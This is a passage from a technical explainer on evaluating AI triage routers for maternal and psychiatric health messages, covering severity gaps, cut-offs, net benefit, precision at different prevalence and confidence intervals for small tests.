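Doubt about the labels explains part of the low scores for the middle levels of urgency. A clear majority of raters chose "emergency" for 29 cases, but "urgent" for only nine and "intermediate" for six. On the cases with clear agreement, scoring against the clinicians' labels instead of the intended ones raised average accuracy by 10.8 points. Even with the clinicians' labels, the chatbots got 91.9% of emergencies right, 66.7% of urgent cases and 28.9% of intermediate ones. Better labels would narrow the differences between levels but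 wouldn't remove them.

In other fields, too, models can do better on emergencies than on less urgent cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 vignettes and found that they generally recognised immediate emergencies well. They had more trouble with patients who needed a routine appointment or could stay at home.

### Poor ordering or misplaced cut-offs

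A chatbot can give the wrong urgency level because it can't tell which of two patients is more urgent. It can also rank patients correctly but put the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these problems, so the psychiatric researchers tested for them in three ways.

They began with Kendall's tau-b, which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares the cases in pairs:

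$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_p)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the chatbot puts in the same order as the reference labels, and $D$ is the number it puts in the opposite order. $T_r$ counts pairs that share a reference label but not a predicted one, and $T_p$ counts pairs that share a predicted label but not a reference one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

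A chatbot might rate every case exactly one level too high, except emergencies, which are already at the top. On a set split equally among four levels, it would be right 25% of the time, but its tau-b would be 0.91 because it would still rank the levels correctly, except that it would rate urgent and emergency cases the same.

The real chatbots had tau-b values in a narrow range, from 0.785 to 0.867, while their accuracy varied from 42.0% to 71.6%. The more accurate chatbots weren't clearly better at putting cases in order.

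The researchers then fitted a statistical model much like the one above, with a hidden severity scale and cut-offs between the levels. Giving each chatbot its own cut-offs improved the fit considerably. Letting the chatbots also differ in how sharply they distinguished severity added almost nothing (p = 0.59). This suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in their cut-offs.

The last test was the relabelling mentioned earlier, which raised accuracy by about 17 points. For each chatbot, the researchers worked out which level each of its labels should stand for, while keeping the labels in the same order. For example, if a chatbot usually answered "urgent" for intermediate cases, the researchers might count its "urgent" as "intermediate". On newly written messages about the same patients, accuracy improved for all 13 chatbots still available, and none recognised fewer emergencies. Relabelling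 couldn't have helped this much if the errors had come mainly from confusion about which patients were sicker.

Relabelling can't separate two patients who got the same label, so it leaves some errors in place. It can also cause new errors. For example, reading every "urgent" as "intermediate" would move correctly rated urgent cases down a level, even if recognition of emergencies stayed the same, so a tester should check recall at every level after relabelling.

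Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate request, for a recommendation. For all the models, a randomly chosen emergency had a 95–99% chance of getting a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency (an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99). The models' recommendations varied more, because they used different probability thresholds for sending someone to an emergency department.

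The models were worse at ranking borderline cases. When Yamin and colleagues added the textbook emergencies and also counted as emergencies the cases where physicians had been unsure between "now" and "24 to 48 hours", the AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The drop is consistent with such cases being harder to tell apart, though the physicians' own doubt about the labels may also have lowered the figure.

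Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed, so a misplaced cut-off doesn't fully explain the product's misses. The researchers couldn't examine the product itself, because the version in the original test is no longer available and its instructions were never published.

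This evidence may not apply to MATRI. The psychiatric messages contained every relevant fact, but a message such as "Baby moving less than usual" gives a router much less information, so the router may put more cases in the wrong order. The psychiatric chatbots' cut-offs were also too low, whereas a cut-off would have to be too high to explain MATRI's missed same-day patients. Jha and colleagues could test the pre-answer check by changing its same-day cut-off of 0.30. The post-answer check has no numerical cut-off, so they would have to reword the language model's instructions and rerun the test.

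### How the scoring rule changes the gap

The severity gap can grow, disappear or change sign when a tester scores the same replies differently. In the table, a positive gap means recall is higher for emergencies. The middle level is same-day care for MATRI and care within 24 to 48 hours for the other two tests. The figure with an asterisk is derived.

| Test | Scoring rule | Middle level | Emergencies | Gap in points |
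|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRI | Escalated at all | 80.0% | 97.0% | +17 |
| MATRI | Exact level | 19.3%* | 86.7% | +67 |
| 15 psychiatric chatbots | Escalated at all | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 15 psychiatric chatbots | Exact level | 52.4% | 94.4% | +42 |
| ChatGPT Health | Escalated at all | 98.8% | 100% | +1 |
| ChatGPT Health | Exact level | 76.9% | 48.4% | −29 |

If ratings of "urgent" and "emergency" both count as escalations, the psychiatric chatbots escalated all 835 emergency and urgent cases, including 23 emergencies they had rated only as urgent. They also escalated about 80% of intermediate cases and a few routine ones, or roughly four in ten of the cases in those two groups combined. Because the chatbots escalated so many cases that didn't need it, the lack of a recall gap between emergencies and urgent cases is weak evidence that they could recognise urgent cases.

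When only the exact level counts, ChatGPT Health shows the opposite pattern, with lower recall for emergencies than for same-day cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which would help it on urgent cases and hurt it on emergencies. The pattern also depends on which cases are included. Adding the 128 replies about classic emergencies to the original 64 raises exact-level recall for emergencies to 83% (159 of 192), 6 points above recall for same-day cases. The original emergency vignettes don't produce the reversal in every system. According to the psychiatric study, OpenEvidence, another AI system, under-triaged 12.5% of them, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health.

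The single-scale model can produce both patterns. Raising its upper cut-off from 1.9 to 3.0 lowers exact-level recall from 86% to 50% for emergency-now cases and raises it from 28% to 66% for same-day cases. The order of the patients doesn't change, and neither does escalation recall, which depends only on the lower cut-off. Same-day is also harder to score well on because it is a middle level, so its cases can be rated too high or too low, whereas emergencies can only be rated too low.

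Testers should state the scoring rule alongside any gap in recall between severity levels, and report both escalation recall and exact-level recall for each level. A gap in escalation recall means the router failed to escalate a larger share of patients at one level than at another, while a gap in exact-level recall may only mean that it sent many patients at one level to care sooner than necessary.

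### When the gap matters

How much the gap matters depends partly on how many patients need each kind of care. MATRI's test has equal numbers of emergency-now and same-day cases, but a real service may well get more same-day cases. Suppose 100 women need care immediately and 400 need it that day. At MATRI's rates, the router would miss three of the first group and 80 of the second. Its overall recall would be 83%, compared with 88.5% in the test, solely because the mix of cases is different.

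The harm from each miss depends on what happens next. A woman who notices in the morning that her baby is moving less could have an emergency by night. If the router doesn't flag her message, the ordinary answer may mention warning signs, or it may reassure her enough that she waits. The platform behind MATRI sends its users information once a week, so several days could pass before she hears from it again, unless she writes first. A woman whose breast infection is missed might have more time to notice that she is getting worse and write again. Testers should therefore read the missed same-day cases individually, since two routers with 80% recall could miss very different patients.

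Sending an emergency-now patient to same-day care also delays care. A woman who is bleeding heavily may finish the housework or wait for her husband to come home if the message tells her to get care today. If it arrives at nine in the evening, when the local clinic has closed, she may wait until morning, whereas a message telling her to get emergency care now would have sent her to a hospital. The 14 emergencies that MATRI downgraded deserve as much attention as the four it passed through.

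A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A developer could remove MATRI's gap by making the router miss 20% of emergency-now cases as well, or by escalating every message. Developers should aim to catch more same-day patients without missing more emergencies, and to keep false alarms at a level patients and clinics can tolerate.

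## Weighing false alarms against missed emergencies

A router can always catch more patients who need care by escalating more readily, but it then also sends more people to a clinic unnecessarily. Whoever sets the cut-off has to decide how many unneeded trips to accept for each additional patient caught. Jha and colleagues write that MATRI's policy is deliberately weighted towards over-escalation rather than missed emergencies, but they don't say by how much. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a false-alarm rate of 13.3% is too high, too low or about right.

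### The break-even probability

Suppose a message has probability $p$ of coming from a patient who needs care now or that day. Let $M$ be the harm of passing it through if she does need care, and $F$ the harm of escalating it if she doesn't. Passing the message through does an average harm of $pM$, and escalating it does an average harm of $(1-p)F$. Escalating is the better choice when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

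If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the router should escalate any message with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being urgent. It should then escalate a message even when there is a 95% chance that it isn't urgent.

| How many times as bad a miss is | Escalate when the probability of need is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Only the ratio of the harm from a missed emergency to the harm from a false alarm matters, so clinicians don't have to put a value on a death. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how to get the ratio by asking doctors how many patients they would test to find one case. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. This means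 the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and would do a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 10%. A maternal health service could ask its clinicians the largest number of women they would send to a clinic to find one who needed to be there. An answer of 21 would mean a ratio of 20 to 1.

The ratio of false alarms to true emergencies implied by a cut-off applies only to messages at that cut-off. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes using a 10% cut-off as accepting nine false positives for each true positive, which a reader could mistake for a target precision of 10%. Most messages that a good router escalates have a probability of being an emergency well above the cut-off, so its precision should be well above 10% too.

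How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. It may send one of MATRI's users on a long journey but take one of Noora's nurses only a few minutes, so Noora can justify a lower cut-off. The cut-off should also be lower when treatment makes a big difference to the outcome, because the delay caused by a missed emergency then does more harm.

A single ratio also treats all care-needing cases alike. Suppose clinicians judge missing an emergency-now case to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a same-day case 10 times as bad. If a message has a 1% chance of being an emergency-now case and a 5% chance of being a same-day case, the expected harm of passing it through is 0.01 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0. The expected harm of escalating it is 0.94, the chance of a false alarm, so the router should escalate, even though neither risk would justify escalation on its own.

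### Precision when few messages are urgent

Prevalence, the share of all messages that are care-needing, has a large effect on precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

MATRI's recall of 88.5% and false-alarm rate of 13.3% would give these results in services with different prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision |
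|---|---|
| 60% (the test set) | 91% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 12% |
| 1% | 6% |

If 2% of messages come from patients who need care, that is 200 in every 10,000. The router would catch 177 of them, miss 23 and raise about 1,307 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten of the women it sends to a clinic wouldn't need to be there, even though its error rates would be the same as in the test.

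The calculation holds only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the messages change, and they may not. The 60 profiles in MATRI's test that needed no urgent care cover combinations of symptoms, while many real messages are about food or vitamins and are easier to get right. On 781 real questions, the router sent one of its expert-written templates only 17 times, and at least two of those were refusals to answer. A false-alarm rate of 13.3% would have produced around 100 false alarms. This comparison is rough because the 17 may leave out escalations by the post-answer check. The 12% is a reason for caution about the test's 91%, but it isn't a forecast of what a clinic would see.

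### Comparing the router with one that escalates everything

A test should show that the router does better than having no router and escalating either every message or none. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* calculates the first of these baselines for its test, in which 25 of 50 vignettes needed emergency care. Always recommending the emergency department would miss no emergencies, but it would also send in the 25 other cases and score 50% for accuracy. In three runs, Qwen 3.8-MAX and DeepSeek V4 sent in every emergency and none of the other cases, so they beat this baseline however false alarms are weighed against missed emergencies.

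In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 sent no one to the emergency department unnecessarily but missed five of 75 emergencies, counting each run separately. Sending every case to the emergency department would have avoided the five misses but caused 75 false alarms, so that would be better if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

Net benefit puts both mistakes on one scale. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula in counts, where $n$ is the number of messages and $p_t$ is the cut-off probability from the table above:

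$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction equals $F/M$. With a ratio of 20 to 1 it is 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel one caught patient. Multiplying the net benefit by the number of messages gives a number of patients. A net benefit of 112 in 10,000 messages is as good as catching 112 patients without any false alarms. Escalating nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

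The next table applies MATRI's rates to 10,000 messages, of which 2% need care.

| How many times as bad a miss is | Net benefit of the router | Net benefit of escalating everything | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −84 | −1,760 | Escalate nothing |
| 10 | 46 | −780 | Router |
| 20 | 112 | −290 | Router |
| 100 | 164 | 102 | Router |
| 500 | 174 | 180 | Escalate everything |

The router is the best of the three for any ratio between about 7 and 370. That range is wide enough that a service could conclude the router is worth having without agreeing on an exact ratio.

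On MATRI's own test set, however, sending every woman to a clinic does better than using the router if one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms. Its net benefit is 261 in 450 messages, compared with 238 for the router. It would have avoided the router's 31 misses but added 156 false alarms, or about five for each miss avoided. The router does worse here because most messages in the test set were urgent. With the same ratio and error rates, it is the best policy wherever between about 0.75% and 27% of messages need care. A tester should therefore calculate net benefit using the proportion of messages that need care in the service that will use the router.

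The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, although a clinic that could absorb ten extra patients a day might be overwhelmed by a hundred. The always-escalate policy would therefore probably be worse in practice than it appears in the table. At Noora, flagging every message would be the same as having no router, because the nurses would still have to work out which messages to open first.

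Vickers and colleagues warn against using such a table to choose the ratio. It would be circular to choose a range because the router looks good in it. Clinicians should first agree on a reasonable range, and the tester should then check whether the router beats both simple policies throughout it. If MATRI's partners settled on 10 to 50, for example, the router would pass at 2% prevalence.

### Moving the cut-off

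The last section's severity model can show how many more false alarms come with catching more patients. In that model, a router escalates every message above a single severity cut-off. Its error rates are close to MATRI's when the cut-off is 1.1. In the table, 10,000 messages include 100 same-day cases and 100 emergency-now cases.

| Cut-off | Same-day cases caught | Emergency-now cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 20 to 1 |
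|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 66 | 92 | 537 | 131 |
| 1.1 | 82 | 97 | 1,330 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 99 | 3,024 | 42 |
| None (escalate everything) | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | −290 |

Lowering the cut-off from 1.1 to 0.5 catches about 14 more patients, 12 of them same-day cases, but causes about 1,690 more false alarms, or about 120 for each extra patient. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the change isn't worth making.

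A developer who judged the same change on a test set like MATRI's would reach the opposite conclusion and see it as an obvious improvement. With 135 same-day cases, 135 emergency-now cases and 180 others, the lower cut-off catches about 19 more patients and raises 31 more false alarms, fewer than two for each extra patient caught. The router and the change are the same, and only the number of women with nothing urgent differs.

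At 20 to 1, the best cut-off is about 1.6, which is higher than the present one. Raising it would prevent nearly 800 false alarms, but the router would miss 16 more same-day cases and five more emergency-now cases. Many clinicians would refuse to let five more women with emergencies go unflagged for that. If so, they think missing an emergency is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the tester should ask them for separate ratios for the two levels of urgency. The tester can also work backwards from a cut-off to the ratio it implies. At this prevalence, a cut-off of 1.1 would be best if a miss were about 64 times as bad as a false alarm.

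Most routers, including MATRI's, don't have a single severity score, but a tester can make the same comparison without one. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same labelled messages and measures the change in recall at each urgency level and in the false-alarm rate. The tester then uses those changes to estimate how many extra patients the new version would catch in a month of real messages, and how many extra false alarms it would raise. If the number of extra false alarms per extra patient caught is below the agreed ratio, the new version is better.

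### Cut-offs for language models

A language model that answers "go to hospital" or "stay at home" also has a cut-off, even if nobody chose it. Yamin and colleagues studied six models, each at three settings for how much it reasoned before answering. From the probabilities and recommendations described earlier, they estimated how many times worse a miss was than a false alarm, judging by each model's choices. When the researchers didn't state any priorities, the models behaved as though a miss was worse, but the ratio varied considerably between models and even between settings of the same model. Replacing a router's model, or changing its reasoning setting to save money, could therefore move the cut-off without anyone noticing.

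They then told the models in ordinary language how serious a miss was compared with a false alarm, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when they weren't allowed to reason. With reasoning, telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. That result is based on the same four emergency vignettes as the original test, so other cases might show a smaller gain or more unnecessary referrals.

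The alternative is to ask the model for a probability and let ordinary software apply the cut-off. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the messages given a probability of 5% really need care. Most of the models weren't well calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give an example of how this can cause harm. Dividing every probability by 10 leaves the patients in the same order, so a measure of ranking wouldn't change, but a patient whose risk is 40% now appears to have a risk of 4%. A router with a cut-off of 4.8% wouldn't flag her.

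Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The tester tries different values and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of false alarms and missed emergencies on those cases. This method doesn't depend on what the model's scores represent, so it would also suit MATRI's pre-answer check, whose cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.50 are similarity scores, not probabilities. The reviewed cases need the same mix of urgency as the service's messages, or the tester must weight them to match.

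A cut-off chosen this way often does worse on new messages. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs for when a model should ask the patient for more information. They allowed the model to ask in at most 10% of the development cases where it didn't need to. On new cases, the rate was 15% with one way of querying the model and 16% with another. A clinic with a firm limit on false alarms should therefore aim for a rate somewhat below it when choosing a cut-off.

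### Noora Health's three systems

Jagga and colleagues compared versions of Noora's software on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. Every version used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same English translations.

The original version gave the model a list of danger signs and asked whether the message was an emergency. In the second version, the team replaced the list with rules that Noora's clinicians had written down. Some of these rules cover combinations of symptoms. For example, abdominal pain is an emergency with vaginal bleeding but not by itself. In the third version, called TRACE, the model only picks out symptoms and details about the patient, using a vocabulary that links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Ordinary software then applies the rules to decide whether the message is an emergency. The team also tested TRACE without the step that infers details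 such as the stage of pregnancy from the message.

The published recall and precision figures convert to these counts:

| | Recall | Precision | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger-sign list | 0.565 | 0.654 | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Written rules | 0.837 | 0.586 | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 0.810 | 0.620 | 119 | 28 | 73 |
| TRACE without inferred details | 0.810 | 0.626 | 119 | 28 | 71 |
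| Escalating everything | 1.000 | 0.344 | 147 | 0 | 280 |

The written rules caught 40 more emergencies than the list they replaced, and raised 43 more false alarms. Precision fell from 0.654 to 0.586, but clinicians would probably still prefer the rules.

Part of the gain came from flagging more messages, 210 instead of 127. Under the severity model, the original version would have caught about 110 emergencies if its cut-off had been low enough to raise 87 false alarms, as many as the rules raised. The rules caught 123, so on that estimate about 27 of the 40 extra catches came from escalating more readily and 13 from sorting the messages better. The estimate depends on the model's bell curves, so the split could easily be somewhat different.

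TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the written rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms. On this test set, the written rules are better if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as Noora presumably believes. But the difference of four emergencies could be due to chance. Jagga and colleagues chose TRACE because staff can trace each mistake to its cause, though it costs about one and a half times as much to run as the written rules.

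The results differ between patient groups. Among high-risk pregnancies, TRACE caught 29 of 32 emergencies and the written rules caught 26. In routine pregnancy care, TRACE caught 41 of 54 and the written rules caught 46. After birth, both caught 33 of 38, but about half of the messages they flagged were false alarms. These groups are small, so the differences between the two systems may not appear in a larger set of messages.

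When a mistake can be traced to one rule, a developer can correct that rule without moving the cut-off for every message. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because its blood pressure rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk. Widening that rule would catch similar women and could add false alarms only about blood pressure. TRACE also wrongly flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, because another rule covered any prolonged bleeding after birth. Narrowing that rule would remove such false alarms, but clinicians have to make sure it still covers women who are bleeding dangerously.

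### Why the live figure isn't comparable

On the test set, 73 of the 192 messages that TRACE flagged were false alarms, or 38%. Since launch, nurses have marked 17.8% of flagged messages as over-escalated. Both figures are shares of flagged messages, so false alarms appear to have fallen by half.

The false-alarm rates from the test and from live use measure different things. For the test, two clinicians labelled each message independently. In live use, a nurse sees the software's flag, and it counts as a false alarm only if she marks it as wrong. If she is busy, agrees too readily or answers the patient without correcting the flag, the false alarm counts as a correct escalation. If 38% of the 28,535 flagged messages were false alarms, there would be about 10,850, but nurses marked only about 5,080. Some of that gap may be real improvement, and some may be false alarms that nobody marked.

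The messages are different too. TRACE raised false alarms on 73 of the 280 test messages that weren't emergencies, or 26%. In live use it has flagged only 18.7% of all messages, including real emergencies, so its false alarm rate must be lower than it was in the test. Live messages must therefore be easier on average than the test messages, unless the software has become much less likely to flag them. Clinicians have changed the software by adding 48 rules, but new rules for spotting emergencies would normally increase the number of flags.

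A lower share of emergencies in live use would have the opposite effect, because false alarms would make up more of the flagged messages. The published figures aren't enough to separate these effects. Noora could separate them by having two clinicians label a few hundred randomly chosen flagged messages without seeing the nurses' corrections. It says it is setting up a process to check how accurate those corrections are.

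### Attempts to reduce both errors

Changing the cut-off reduces either missed emergencies or false alarms, but increases the other. To reduce both, a router has to get better at telling urgent messages from the rest. Two systems tested in 2026 try to do this in different ways.

Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each of a set of possible actions instead of a written answer. You et al., who report no relationship with the company, compared it with four general-purpose models on 453 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians had sorted these into emergencies, non-emergencies, and conversations where the urgency depended on something the patient hadn't mentioned. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning and took the option with the highest probability as the answer.

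| | Emergencies recognised (of 139) | Unclear cases sent for emergency care (of 180) | Non-emergencies sent for emergency care (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 133 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 134 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT Luna | 135 | 63 | 6 |
| GPT Sol | 137 | 30 | 3 |

Jev recommended emergency care unnecessarily for the fewest people, but GPT Sol recognised four more emergencies while making 12 more unnecessary recommendations. Which is better again depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Jev's low number of false alarms is also partly due to the middle option, which it chose for 61 of the 134 non-emergencies. Jev would have advised those patients to seek emergency care under certain conditions, and some might have gone.

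Jev's probabilities had the lowest error of the five, with a Brier score of 0.299, only slightly below GPT Sol's 0.306. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. However, more accurate probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. On part of CARE-Bench, the staged test that allows a model to ask for more information, Jev again had the lowest Brier score but recognised only 22 of the 26 cases needing urgent care, while GPT Sol recognised all 26.

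Taking the most probable option treats every mistake as equally bad, which wastes the main advantage of having probabilities. A message with a 40% chance of being an emergency is classed as a non-emergency, although the router should escalate at 4.8% if a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. You and colleagues didn't test a cut-off that gives missed emergencies more weight. Such a test would show how many of them Jev could catch and how many more false alarms it would raise, at about two cents per thousand messages.

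The other system relies on written guidelines, as Noora's does. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows the guidelines nurses use to advise callers by telephone. Vstorm, a Polish company, built it under an agreement with the guidelines' owner, LaGrange Medical Software. A language model reads the nurse's notes on a call and selects one of 314 guidelines. It then answers that guideline's yes-or-no questions, which cover every level of care from calling an ambulance to staying at home. The software recommends the most urgent level of care for which any answer is "yes".

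The researchers tested it on 566 invented calls and compared it with the same model, GPT-5.2, without the guidelines. In the table, over-triage and under-triage are shares of all calls.

| | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with the text of the selected guideline | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Both errors fell, and most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline to read. Answering the questions one by one added about five points of accuracy.

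But the test was very favourable to ALLMTS. LaGrange's own clinical team wrote the calls from first drafts by a language model, and designed each one to test a particular question in the guidelines. The correct answer was whatever the guideline recommended, on a scale with 14 levels. GPT-5.2, used on its own, was therefore marked down for departing from a policy it hadn't seen, and for errors as small as one level. When the researchers asked it to choose between five broad levels, its over-triage was 25%. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to test a system on cases written for the guidelines it follows.

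ALLMTS did much worse on vignettes from elsewhere. It gave the right level for 41% of one set of 43, and more than half of its errors were failures to give any answer. On 37 of the vignettes from the 2015 symptom-checker audit, it was right 58% of the time, and most of its errors were wrong levels rather than missing answers. Clinical experts judged that the outside vignettes left out details needed to apply the guidelines. A service whose patients leave out the same kind of detail would still face this problem. ALLMTS treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, which is reasonable after a nurse has asked the questions but risky when the only information is a short message from a patient. Its developers are working on a version that can ask for missing details.

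## What a test of 150 cases can and cannot show

In MATRI's first test, published in March 2026, the router escalated 78 of the 90 cases that needed care, a recall of 86.7%. If MATRI's partners had written another 90 cases in the same way, the router might have escalated 75 of them, or 81. The 86.7% is therefore an estimate of the router's true recall, the share it would escalate from an endless supply of such cases. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true recall that are reasonably compatible with the result.

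### How to calculate the interval

The textbook method for calculating a 95% confidence interval takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors (a measure of how much the share would vary from one test to another). It assumes that the results of repeated tests would follow a bell curve. This works for thousands of cases but can give impossible values for a few dozen. For the 43 of 45 emergency-now cases that MATRI escalated, the interval runs from 90% to 102%.

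Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes to see how often the textbook 95% interval contained the true value. It did so only 92.5% of the time at 100 cases, and less often in smaller tests. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate by hand. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion, based on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 cases.

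The Wilson interval contains every true recall that would make the observed result unsurprising. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 78 of 90, this comes to (0.888 ± 0.073) / 1.043, or 78% to 92%. The March test's intervals for same-day cases and false alarms are wider, because each is based on fewer cases. The interval for emergency-now cases is about as wide as the first one, even though it has half as many cases behind it, because intervals get narrower as the observed share approaches 100%:

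| Measure | Count | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation recall, all care-needing cases | 78 of 90 | 86.7% | 78% to 92% |
| Escalation recall, emergency-now cases | 43 of 45 | 95.6% | 85% to 99% |
| Escalation recall, same-day cases | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | 64% to 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 9 of 60 | 15.0% | 8% to 26% |

The "95%" means that if many testers each wrote their own set of cases and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

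Apart from the two split recalls, the false-alarm rate is based on fewer cases than any other figure a clinic would use for planning. In a service where 2% of messages need care, an 8% rate would mean about 800 false alarms in every 10,000 messages, which a clinic might be able to handle. A 26% rate would mean about 2,600, which might be too many.

### Is the severity gap real?

The March test had a severity gap of 18 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. The router missed 12 of the 90 care-needing cases. If urgency made no difference, those 12 would be a random draw from 45 emergency-now cases and 45 same-day cases. The chance of drawing two or fewer emergency-now cases is 1.3%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.03.

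That is fairly good evidence that the router catches a larger share of emergency-now cases. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too high on small samples, so the evidence may be slightly stronger than a p-value of 0.03 would indicate. But the result also depends on the labels. If two of the ten missed same-day patients didn't really need care that day, removing them would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

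The size of the gap is much less certain. Combining the two Wilson intervals by the hybrid score method gives an interval for the difference of 4 to 32 points. A 4-point gap would hardly matter to most services, but with a 32-point gap the router would miss about a third of same-day patients even if it caught every emergency.

The intervals for the two recalls overlap slightly, since one starts at 85% and the other ends at 87%. This overlap doesn't mean that the test found no difference. Arawjo warns against comparing intervals by eye, because overlapping error bars don't show which result is better. The tester should calculate an interval or a p-value for the difference itself.

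The later test had a similar gap in each of its three languages. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.006 in English, 0.02 in Hindi and 0.07 in Assamese. All three sets describe the same patients, so these aren't three separate confirmations. If the partners happened to write unusually hard same-day cases, all three languages would show the gap.

### Perfect scores

In the later test, the router escalated all 45 emergency-now cases in English. The Wilson interval for this result runs from 92% to 100%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8%. The textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any misses on the basis of only 45 cases.

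When a test finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the miss rate. For 45 cases, this "rule of three" gives 6.7%, slightly lower than the Wilson figure because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A router with a true miss rate of 7% would miss 70 of every 1,000 women with an emergency, yet it would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score on 45 cases.

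A perfect score on a smaller sample is even weaker evidence. MATRI made four emergency escalations among 781 real questions, and Jha and colleagues report that three maternal-health experts judged all four appropriate. The Wilson interval for four out of four has a lower bound of 51%.

### How many cases would be enough

A tester who wants to support a claim such as "recall is above 95%" can work out the number of cases in advance. If the true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of catching $n$ cases in a row would be $0.95^n$. That falls below 5% at 59 cases, so 59 emergencies with no misses would support the claim. Allowing one miss takes more cases:

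| Claim | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the number of cases before starting, because adding cases after a miss until the total reaches 93 would give a weak router a second chance to pass.

These are the smallest tests that could support each claim, and a good router can easily fail them. A router with a true recall of 99% would catch all 59 cases only 55% of the time. To avoid rejecting good routers, a tester needs a larger set and a rule that allows a few misses.

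Telling two good systems apart takes far more cases. Suppose one router has a true recall of 88% and another 92%, and each is tested on its own set of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of care-needing cases per router is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.88\times0.12 + 0.92\times0.08}{0.04^2} \approx 880$$

With 90 care-needing cases per router, the second router's recall would have to be about 98% for the test to have the same chance of detecting an improvement. Before writing any cases, test designers can use the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) to calculate how many they need to detect a chosen difference.

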